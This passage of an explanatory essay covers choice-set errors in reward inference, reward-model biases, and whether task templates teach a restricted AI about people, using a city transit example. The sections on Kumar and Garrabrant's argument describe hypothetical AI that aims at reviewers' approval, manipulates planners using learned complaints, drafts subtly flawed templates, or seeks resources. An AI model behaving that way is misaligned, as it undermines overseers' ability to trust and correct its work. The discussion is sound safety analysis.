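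Freedman and colleagues classified such errors by two questions. The first is whether the person could really have picked the option that was best for them out of everything in the real and assumed choice sets (A if so, B if not). The second is whether the assumed set leaves out real options (1), adds unreal ones (2) or does both (3). B1 is impossible, because an assumed set that only leaves options out cannot contain a better option than the real set does. They also excluded cases in which the person picks an option missing from the robot's assumed set, since the robot would then detect its mistake and could fall back on a safe course of action.

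They tested each class in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, where a robot had to travel from one corner to a goal in the opposite one. The squares contained varying amounts of lava. A simulated person, whose values covered lava and trip length, demonstrated the best route in their own choice set. The robot inferred those values twice, once assuming the real choice set and once assuming the wrong one, and planned a route each time. *Regret* measures how much worse the second route was by the person's true values, so it is negative if the mistake helped.

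| Class | Could the person pick the best option? | The assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves options out | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.059 |

The planner's mistake about route C helps a thrifty user (class A2), since B was the best route for that user anyway, but harms a user who needs step-free access (class B2).

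The results for A1 and A2 are opposites. In both classes the person would demonstrate the same route from either set, so swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is exactly zero if each pair of sets is as likely to occur one way round as the other. On a real menu, a program that always assumes the full list doesn't meet this condition, so its mistakes all go in one direction.

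In the worst case, which can occur only in class B3, the robot learned the opposite of the truth. The simulated person could choose between two routes, both long and full of lava, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a choice set in which every other route was shorter and crossed less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted a long trip with as much lava as possible. When the assumed set also included the route the person had rejected, the robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but still inferred that the person liked long trips.

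The average for B3 depends heavily on a few such disasters. The highest regret was 24.7, but the median was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often did not affect the robot's performance. Each class had only 24 cases, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that drawing choice sets mostly at random is unrealistic. In a fifth grid, they made the simulated person more human by having it consider only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and the regret was 0.666.

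### Assuming a longer or a shorter menu

Freedman and colleagues suggested that designers who are unsure should assume a large choice set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, gave the opposite advice. They imagined someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The user cannot keep the cup level and spills at least three quarters of the coffee every time. A robot that assumes the user could have made any movement infers that the user wanted to spill the coffee.

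They proved that, when a user always picks the best available option, a robot can become certain of the wrong values if it assumes too many options, but will at worst learn nothing if it assumes too few. For example, if the journey planner assumed that B was the only route, the user's choice would leave its estimate at 50 per cent, and it would still recommend C once the lift was working.

Jonnavittula and Losey then built a robot that compares a demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as the same movement with small slips of the joystick. Ten students each tried to teach a robot arm three tasks. The new method estimated their goals more accurately than a method that assumed they could demonstrate anything, and the students rated it higher. The students could not demonstrate the tasks properly, so the test favoured a method that allows for human limitations.

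The two teams also disagree about confidence. In the experiments by Freedman and colleagues, robots that assumed extra options tended to be underconfident in their conclusions, while Jonnavittula and Losey found them overconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof requires a perfectly rational user, but their simulations with imperfect users gave the same result, so the disagreement may come from the tasks or from how each team built its choice sets.

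The case for assuming fewer options is stronger when a menu may lack what somebody needs. Freedman and colleagues based their advice partly on A2, where the person could pick the best option, but the user who needs step-free access could not. A menu's owner can often avoid guessing by storing the list that each user saw. This would have corrected the journey planner, but it would not have helped with the peanuts, because a record of what was on the shelf does not show what the shopper noticed.

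Economists have the same difficulty inferring shoppers' preferences from their purchases. According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), researchers most often assume that everyone chose from the full range of products or a known part of it, and the inference from choices to preferences fails when they cannot observe the choice sets, the options each person chose from. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimated the share each of five brands would have if every buyer considered all of them. In one market, a brand came fourth with 17 per cent when the researchers took the choice sets as known, and first with 50 per cent when they allowed for unknown ones. The true shares are unknown, so the comparison shows only how much the estimates depend on the assumption about choice sets.

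Research on training language models also still assumes that people have complete information about the menu, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists as a limitation of its model of choice. Another remedy is to ask the user. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes targeted questions for cases where people's feedback does not cover everything that matters. The journey planner could ask whether the user can manage steps.

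### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human choice is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how far real behaviour can differ from the standard models before a system that infers rewards draws wrong conclusions. According to the summary of their results in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a model in which people always choose the best option tolerates no error, whereas the exponential formula tolerates quite a range.

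Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a tiny error in the model of a person's behavior can in principle make the inferred reward very wrong. But their example requires the person to deviate from the model on exactly the actions the system observes. Under a condition that many ordinary biases satisfy, they proved that the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the real ones.

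That guarantee is weakest for people hurt by a missing option. When the planner wrongly adds route C, its model is still nearly right about people who would not have taken C anyway. The divergence is 0.28 for a thrifty user and 1.86 for a user who needs step-free access.

### Errors that remain when the menu is known

Even with a complete record of the menu, the formula can rank options wrongly. It implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is on the menu, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a menu of favourite pets. If people are equally likely to choose "dog" or "cat", the formula predicts that adding "feline" will reduce the dog's share from a half to a third, even though "feline" means the same as "cat".

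The same problem can mislead a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices to score a chatbot's answers. Xu and colleagues collected answers about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, short ones from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to simulate people who preferred the informative answers about 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred one in about 70 per cent of tests. When each menu instead held one short answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50 per cent.

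The informative answers together still received about 70 per cent of the choices. If split evenly, that was about 23 per cent each, less than the short answer's 30 per cent, so the formula gives the short answer the highest score. The experiment used one question and no human judges, but the arithmetic applies to any menu with near-duplicates. The employer's travel form lists "hire car" and "own car" separately. If 40 per cent of staff want to drive and don't mind whose car they use, while 30 per cent want the train, the train may appear to be the favourite.

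Defaults and inattention cause a different problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a choice between two options using its *log odds*, the natural logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's:

log odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they give it, and η is the pull of a default or of the order of the options. If β and η are both zero, the choice is in effect a coin toss, so it carries a full bit of information but none about what the person values. An even split between two options may mean that they are equally good, or that people cannot easily see which is better.

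Xing proved that no number of observed choices is enough on its own to separate value, attention and defaults. Suppose 73 per cent of employees leave "plane" selected and the rest switch to "train", so the log odds of flying are about 1. The employees may prefer flying (βΔ = 1, η = 0), or they may have no preference and leave the default alone (βΔ = 0, η = 1). The travel office could distinguish these explanations by preselecting "plane" for a random half of the staff and "train" for the others. If both defaults have equally strong effects, averaging the log odds of flying in the two groups cancels η and leaves βΔ. The office would still not know whether a small βΔ meant that staff cared little about how they travelled or had not thought about the choice.

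Xing also examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models. If each model had a single score, A's lead over C would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Departures from this pattern made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the votes, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where they arose only by chance. This is decent evidence against a single score for each model, but not evidence that inattention is the cause, because, as Xing notes, combining votes from different people on different questions can produce the same result.

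### When the menu changes what people want

All of this assumes that people have preferences before they see the menu. Someone new to a task may still be forming them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that people could follow the exponential formula perfectly only if they already estimated the value of every option correctly. It studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning those values.

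Other models let an option's value depend on the rest of the menu. *DeepHalo* (2026) gives each option a basic value and adds an adjustment for every other option, every pair of other options, and so on. This can represent the *decoy effect*, in which a clearly inferior alternative makes an option more attractive, and the *compromise effect*, in which two extreme alternatives make a middle one more attractive. With every adjustment included, the model needs 128 numbers to describe one option on a menu of eight. Treating the basic value as what someone really wants can be a mistake, since Luce and Raiffa's diner had a good reason to want steak after seeing frog's legs on the menu.

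The experiments on answer lists cast doubt on whether preferences are always fixed before people are given options. Hardly any of Pew's voters named energy policy unless an interviewer had listed it. Fixed preferences could explain this if most voters who heard no list never thought of energy, so that it was missing from their choice set. But hearing "energy policy" may also have persuaded some voters that it mattered. In that case, even a system with a perfect record of the list could not infer what they had wanted beforehand, because they had not yet wanted anything in particular. An engineer who picks "least material" from a template's list of goals may likewise have had no particular goal before seeing the list.

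## Whether a menu passes human purposes to a restricted AI

Researchers use reward inference to build systems that learn what people want. The designers of a restricted AI, by contrast, want to give it a task while teaching it as little as possible about the people who set the task. Whether a menu achieves this depends on why it might be dangerous for the AI to model humans and on what information the AI gets through the menu.

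### The case for an AI without a human model

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant imagine an advanced AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its builders first test it on an invented city, then on some stranger ones. The designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies arguments and measurements in their favour. The builders must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

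Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI more if it had no model of humans, because it could not then aim at its judges' approval. A design that merely looks good may be easier to produce than one that is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare an AI that knows its judges to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. A high mark is then weaker evidence that the student knows the subject. They want an *independent audit*, in which the AI's output depends as little as possible on information about how its judges think.

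Even if the AI has no model of humans, builders who keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the AI may still end up with a version whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when the builders revise the AI, whereas an AI with a human model can take its judges into account throughout its search for a design.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objects that an audit tests whether a design does what people want, so an AI that passes must already have some information about that. In a menu-driven system, the information could come from the templates. A transit AI might produce short journeys because its success criterion rewards them, while having no information about how planners judge a proposal. So Shah is right that the audit cannot be completely independent, but it can still be more independent than an audit of an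 AI that has information about its judges.

The other main argument is about bugs. Developers might intend to give an AI a limited task but accidentally build one that pursues some objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant ask what would happen if a programmer had also reversed the objective's sign. An AI with an abstract objective, such as solving puzzles, would do less damage than one whose objective described what people value, because the second would pursue whatever people most want to avoid. They add that outsiders could try to control an AI that cares about human values by threatening those values.

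Shah doubts that anyone will build a general-purpose AI around a single formula that nobody can correct. A template's success criterion is also a single formula, but people can correct it between requests. If the formula had the wrong sign, a transit AI might return the network with the longest journeys, and a planner would notice at once.

### What such an AI gives up

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is not obvious how to put an AI without a human model to good use. One difficulty is translating tasks into precise terms. Another is that even an AI that had mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing would not by itself bring about a better future. Written objectives also tend to leave out things people care about. That is one reason researchers have turned to systems that work out what people mean, and these systems need human models. For some tasks, copying aspects of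 human thinking may also be the approach that works best.

They also admit that tasks carry some information about the people who set them. A transit network is for human passengers, so any description of the task includes some information about them. Even an abstract puzzle carries a little information about its author, especially if the author designed it to represent a human problem.

Shah's main objection is that keeping an AI ignorant of people means giving up some human oversight. People can correct an AI by judging its results or its reasoning. Judging results need not reveal much about the judges, and for some tasks a program could do it instead, for example by measuring journey times. But judgements of reasoning depend on how people think, so an AI that learns from them also learns about people. If developers withhold these judgements, the AI may find ways of getting good results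 that no human overseer would have accepted.

In a debate with Shah, Garrabrant agreed that letting an AI work out its own way of reasoning is also risky, and was unsure which approach was riskier. But Garrabrant thought people had a better chance of telling whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people than whether an AI that thinks about people was manipulating them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and thought that how much an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task, since physics requires little knowledge of them and marketing requires a lot. Both thought that AI without human models would probably not be enough to solve the wider safety problem, but Garrabrant still wanted more research on it because all the alternatives seemed unsatisfactory.

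A task template is the kind of case that worries Shah, because its success criterion depends only on results. Developers could still inspect the AI's reasoning without using what they found to train it. They might then find bad reasoning but be unable to correct it without teaching the AI something about how they think.

### Scope, criterion and knowledge

A restricted AI could inherit the assumptions of its menu's authors in three ways:

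- *Scope.* The AI performs only the tasks that the authors thought worth offering.
- *Criterion.* Each template fixes what counts as success.
- *Knowledge.* The AI learns something about people from the menu.

Scope is the easiest question to settle, because a closed list limits requests no matter how little the AI knows about people. AlphaFold Server's list contains only molecules, yet it leaves out most candidate drugs. An AI without a model of people is also poorly placed to report a gap in its menu. If a city's menu has templates for bus and metro lines but none for footpaths, the AI has no way of knowing that some residents would rather walk.

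An AI's scope depends on its training as well as its menu. An AI trained only on transport networks could not design a vaccine even if its users could type whatever they liked. Users can also apply a template to purposes its designers did not intend. A template for connecting places at the lowest cost would work just as well for water pipes or an army's supply depots, if the user entered the right numbers. Safety researchers who chose a menu to keep the AI's work narrow should worry about this flexibility as much as about missing templates.

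An AI will also optimise whatever criterion it receives, whether or not it knows anything about people. This matters more as AI becomes more capable. A weak program given the bridge template, whose criterion is to use the least material, might produce a fairly conventional bridge that happens to be quiet and pleasant to cross. A stronger program will give up both qualities if doing so saves a kilogram of steel.

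Whether the AI learns about people is harder to judge, because it depends on what information the AI receives, how often, and what it can do with it. A detailed example helps separate these factors.

### A template for a city transit network

A transit template might read: "Using the attached population grid, design the bus network that carries the most passengers between __ and __ o'clock, costs no more than __ a day, and requires nobody to walk more than __ metres to a stop." A population grid divides the city into squares and records how many people live in each. Planners combine it with an estimate of how many trips people make between each pair of squares.

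Researchers who use computers to design transit networks have to make the same choices. In *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation*, Duan, Günlük and Samaranayake (2026) planned networks of buses and on-demand cars for the centres of three American cities, aiming to carry as many passengers as possible within a fixed budget.

To fill in the budget field, someone has to name a sum before seeing what it would buy. Duan and colleagues first estimated the cost of serving 90 per cent of trips, then designed networks for that sum and for 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of it. A planner who enters only one figure gets one network and does not learn how many more passengers the network could have carried with a slightly larger budget.

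The field for peak hours reflects an assumption that the most important trips happen at the same time of day. Duan and colleagues took their trips from official records of where employees live and work, and treated them all as travel during a three-hour morning peak. These records omit a pensioner's trip to a clinic, and treating every commute as morning travel puts a night cleaner's trip at the wrong time of day.

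A maximum walking distance presupposes that one limit suits everyone. WMATA's *What We Heard* reports that 64 per cent of people consulted about Washington's bus network preferred a shorter walk with a longer or less direct ride, while 36 per cent preferred a longer walk with a faster ride. Any single limit will suit one group better than the other. Distance is also a poor measure of effort, since 400 metres uphill with shopping is much harder than 400 metres on the flat.

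The limit can also remove people from the calculation. Duan and colleagues began with 99,982 records of homes and workplaces in central Boston and selected 166 stops. They deleted 4,061 records because the home or the workplace was more than 400 metres from the nearest stop, and another 2,946 because both were nearest to the same stop, leaving 92,975. The model calculates the percentage of demand served using only the remaining records, so the deleted trips do not count as unserved.

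In one version of the data, Duan and colleagues also dropped pairs of stops with very little travel between them, to concentrate on busy corridors. This cut the number of pairs from 11,045 to 1,663. It is a sensible way to plan a network of frequent buses, but it excludes people who make unusual journeys, and a planner could not tell from the template's blanks that those pairs had been dropped.

Using the population grid means assuming that people in the same square have the same needs, and that the squares are small enough for the task. In *Smart Transportation Without Neurons*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) planned metro lines for Xi'an on a grid of squares one kilometre wide, whose corners are about 700 metres from the centre. Software that treated everyone as living at the centre could not be used to determine who was within 400 metres of a stop, so a planner could fill in both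 fields correctly and still get a network that broke the walking limit.

Estimates of where people travel have gaps. Michailidis and colleagues used a month of location data from 25 million mobile phones in Xi'an. They had no such data for Amsterdam, so they estimated trips there with a general formula for how people move around cities. Phone data records only the trips people make, so it misses those they have given up because there was no bus. It also covers some groups better than others. When the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's buses, used phone data to redesign its network, staff worked with an organisation of senior citizens to check that the data represented older people's travel, since they are less likely to own smartphones, according to MBTA's *How We Used Data to Design an Equitable Bus Network* (2022).

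### From the template to a formula

Before the AI can start work, software has to compile the completed template into a mathematical objective. For a new metro line, Michailidis and colleagues write it roughly as follows:

maximise U(*Z*) = Σ OD[*a*, *b*], subject to cost(*Z*) ≤ *B* and |*Z*| ≤ *T*

*Z* is the list of squares that get a station, and OD[*a*, *b*] is the number of trips people make from square *a* to square *b*. The sum covers every pair of different squares in *Z*. *B* is the budget, and *T* is the maximum number of stations. The formula contains no words, so it omits most of the reasons behind the template. A planner who described the same task in free text might have revealed much more.

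| Field | What remains after compilation | What a planner might have written |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | An upper limit | The mayor promised not to raise taxes before the election |
| Peak hours | Which trips the software counts | Employers complain when their staff arrive late |
| Maximum walking distance | Which homes and workplaces a stop can serve | Older people on the hill stopped going out after we moved their bus stop |
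| Population grid | A table of numbers | People in the eastern district do not trust us |

An AI could learn from the right-hand column, but not from the middle one, what officials fear, who complains and whom the public distrusts. It could use all of this if it had a reason to manipulate the planners.

Compilation does not weaken the authors' choices, however. The walking limit has the same effect on the network whether it appears as a sentence or as a number. Compilation can also make a choice harder to find. Someone who examined only the formula could not tell that 4,061 Boston records had been deleted.

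A menu also leaves open the choice of what to maximise. Say one possible transit line would carry 900 trips from a rich district and 100 from a poor one, while another would carry 400 from each. The first is better if the aim is to maximise total trips, by 1,000 to 800, but the second is better if the aim is to help the poor district as much as possible.

Michailidis and colleagues tested this in Xi'an and Amsterdam by designing lines under four criteria: total trips, two versions of an index that favours an even spread of benefits, and trips by people in the poorest fifth of squares. In both cities, the lines designed for total trips served the richest areas better than the poorest, and the gap was wider in Amsterdam, where expensive districts dominate the centre. The line designed to help the poorest areas also benefited other groups in Xi'an, but in Amsterdam, where the poorest group is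 concentrated in the south-east, it mainly served that group.

The criterion also affected which algorithm performed best. In Amsterdam, a deep-learning method scored highest on total trips and on trips from the poorest areas, while an older genetic algorithm scored highest on both indices of equality. A city that chose its AI by total trips might therefore pick one that shared the benefits less equally.

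Even the definition of "the poorest areas" is the researchers' choice. Michailidis and colleagues identified them by average house price, because such figures are widely available and raise no privacy concerns. A poor tenant in an expensive neighbourhood therefore counts as well off. *Design of Transit Networks* (2026) simplifies in a different way, using one average value for all passengers' time. It also leaves out fares, on the grounds that passengers' payments and the agency's receipts cancel out. That is correct for the total, but it ignores whether some passengers can afford the fare.

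Someone would still have to make these choices even with a better algorithm. Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, judge networks by passengers' costs, the operator's costs, the share of trips without a change, and the share of demand left unserved. No network is best on all four measures, and they conclude that choosing among the efficient ones requires a value judgement. Authors who fix the weights in a template make that judgement for everyone who uses it. If they let users choose the weights instead, they still decide which measures to include.

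### What people wrote in Boston

The MBTA's bus redesign shows what free text can add. The agency published a draft map in May 2022, received more than 20,000 comments, and then changed 85 of the 133 proposed routes, as GBH's *MBTA changes bus routes again after critiques of redesign* (2022) reports. MBTA (2023) counted over 16,000 comments through an online form and 1,400 at meetings and hearings, along with emails, voicemails and eight petitions.

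According to GBH, most of the criticism was about specific changes to routes that people had long used for work, shopping and other regular trips. The issues staff considered included hospital access and how easily older people could walk to a stop. The transit template has no blank for any of these concerns. Its criterion gives no weight to keeping an existing route and weights a hospital trip the same as any other. A planner could reduce the walking limit for everyone but could not set a lower one for older people.

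These comments are a skewed record of what Boston needed. Cho and Wu describe the agency's online hearings, where elected officials spoke first and residents who had chosen to attend then got a few minutes each. Most of these residents asked the agency to keep their own route. Studies of such meetings in general find that older people, car owners and people with higher incomes are over-represented. The changes to 85 routes are good evidence that the draft left out things people cared about, but they do not show whether the final network served the city better, because no comparable city adopted its draft unchanged.

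Comments like these would also be excellent material for building a model of humans. An AI that read all 20,000, and then saw which routes the agency had changed, could learn which complaints succeed and how to design a network that attracts few of them. To prevent this, planners could read the comments themselves and pass on only the result, such as a requirement for a direct line between two numbered squares. The AI would learn that someone wanted the connection, but not that one of the squares contained a hospital.

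### What the AI could learn about people

A menu can limit only what an AI learns from the requests it receives. A language model trained on much of the web has already learned that people dislike long walks, so hiding the labels on a transit template would keep almost nothing from it. The question of what an AI learns from a menu therefore arises only if its developers have kept information about people out of its training.

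A restricted AI can learn more about people from a menu's labels than from the compiled formula. The label "Maximum walking distance for older passengers" shows that passengers age and that age makes walking harder, which the AI could not learn from the number 400 alone. Developers can therefore remove much of what a menu would teach by compiling each request before the AI receives it.

The attached data is harder to clean. A few choices from short lists convey very little, as the bit counts for menus showed, but a population grid can convey much more. The Xi'an grid has 841 squares and therefore about 353,000 pairs, each with an estimate of trips. An AI could find patterns in that table, such as people's tendency to travel towards the centre. A pattern like this is already a human model by the usual definition, because it helps to predict what people do. Compilation cannot remove it, since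 an AI could not plan buses without information about where people travel.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits depends mostly on a narrower kind of knowledge, about what people approve of. Travel data contains little of this, so a transit AI might predict the number of passengers on every line without being able to predict which arguments would win over a planning committee. The distinction is less reassuring for their argument about bugs, because an AI that misbehaved could do more harm if it could predict where people would be.

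An AI can also learn more from many requests than from one. A single request contains one walking limit, which may be peculiar to one planner, while a thousand requests from different cities would show what limits planners usually accept. Corrections reveal even more. If a planner rejects a network and sends the same request with the limit cut from 400 metres to 300, the AI can infer that its last design required people to walk too far. The AI can make these comparisons only if it keeps a record of earlier requests. Even then, it may draw false conclusions if it does not know what else was on the menu, as the journey planner did when it assumed that a step-free route was available.

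How much an AI infers from these clues depends on its capability. A simple optimiser uses the walking limit as a constraint and infers nothing from it. A more capable system might work out that the travellers have limited strength, that they sleep at night, and that somebody who cares about them wrote the template. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) notes that when a question-answering AI is limited to listed answers, the list partly defines the question, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could deduce the aims of whoever wrote the list without being told. Shah raises a further concern about systems far more intelligent than people. If such a system had goals of its own, it might start studying the outside world to get more resources, and a menu would not remove that incentive.

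These claims rest on argument rather than measurement. A developer could test them by training two copies of the same restricted AI, one on templates with their labels and the other on compiled formulas, and checking how well each predicts which designs a panel of planners would approve. If neither did better than a third copy trained on invented cities, they would have learned very little about approval from the menu.

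### Reviewing a written list

A menu that passes on its authors' values also records them in writing. Anyone who reads the transit template can see that it counts passengers and limits walking to a certain distance, and can object to either choice. Such choices are much harder to find in a system that learned its aims from thousands of human ratings. Cities that use the same template can also compare their networks.

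Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI that relies on a similar idea. The programme develops mathematical tools for checking what AI produces. Its director, Nora Ammann, argues in *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis dated May 2026, that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A *specification* is an exact statement of what counts as doing a task acceptably. A computer could prove that a network leaves nobody more than 400 metres from a stop, but the proof would not show that 400 metres was the right limit or that the population grid included everyone.

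The programme therefore funds work on specifications. Some of this work aims to help people state their goals and assumptions, including when nobody has put them into words or when several parties each know only part of what is needed. Other work aims to help people audit a specification by finding unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. An auditing tool for the transit template might search for residents whom the template would leave without a bus. ARIA also funds research on how groups with different interests can agree on acceptable risks, in the hope that specifications will come close to what the people they affect "would endorse on reflection". Ammann lists transport routing and fleet planning among the possible applications.

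The programme aims to produce verified output from AI, not to build AI that is ignorant of people. It expects to use capable general AI, and a tool that helps people express their goals will probably need to understand people fairly well. The approach therefore offers a way to handle the criterion an AI inherits and, to some extent, its scope, but it does not limit what the AI knows.

Developers might try to combine the two approaches by having a general AI help planners write a template and giving a restricted AI only the compiled version. This would violate Kumar and Garrabrant's condition that people, or systems without human models, do the translation. If the general AI knew what reviewers approve of, it could draft a template that looked good to them but contained a serious flaw, and the restricted AI would then follow the flawed template exactly.

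People may also be poor at reviewing specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods. They showed the participants sets of rules in a formal logic and asked whether the rules would keep a simulated player safe and let it complete its task in capture the flag. On average, participants were right only 45 per cent of the time. They tended to approve the rules, which made them especially bad at spotting invalid ones.

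A template in plain English should be easier to review than logical formulas. But the AI works from the compiled formula, so someone also has to check that it matches the template. Tui's passengers could read the word "Miss", but nothing on the screen showed that the software would take it to mean a child.

Reviewers will find it easier to question what a template contains than to notice what it lacks. Showing them the designs it produces may help. Many people would have no opinion about a 400-metre limit in a document but would object to a map without their own bus stop. Planners could show residents several draft networks, find out what the criterion left out, and add it to the template. The new requirement would also give the AI a little more information about what people care about, so correcting the criterion can make it harder to keep the AI ignorant.
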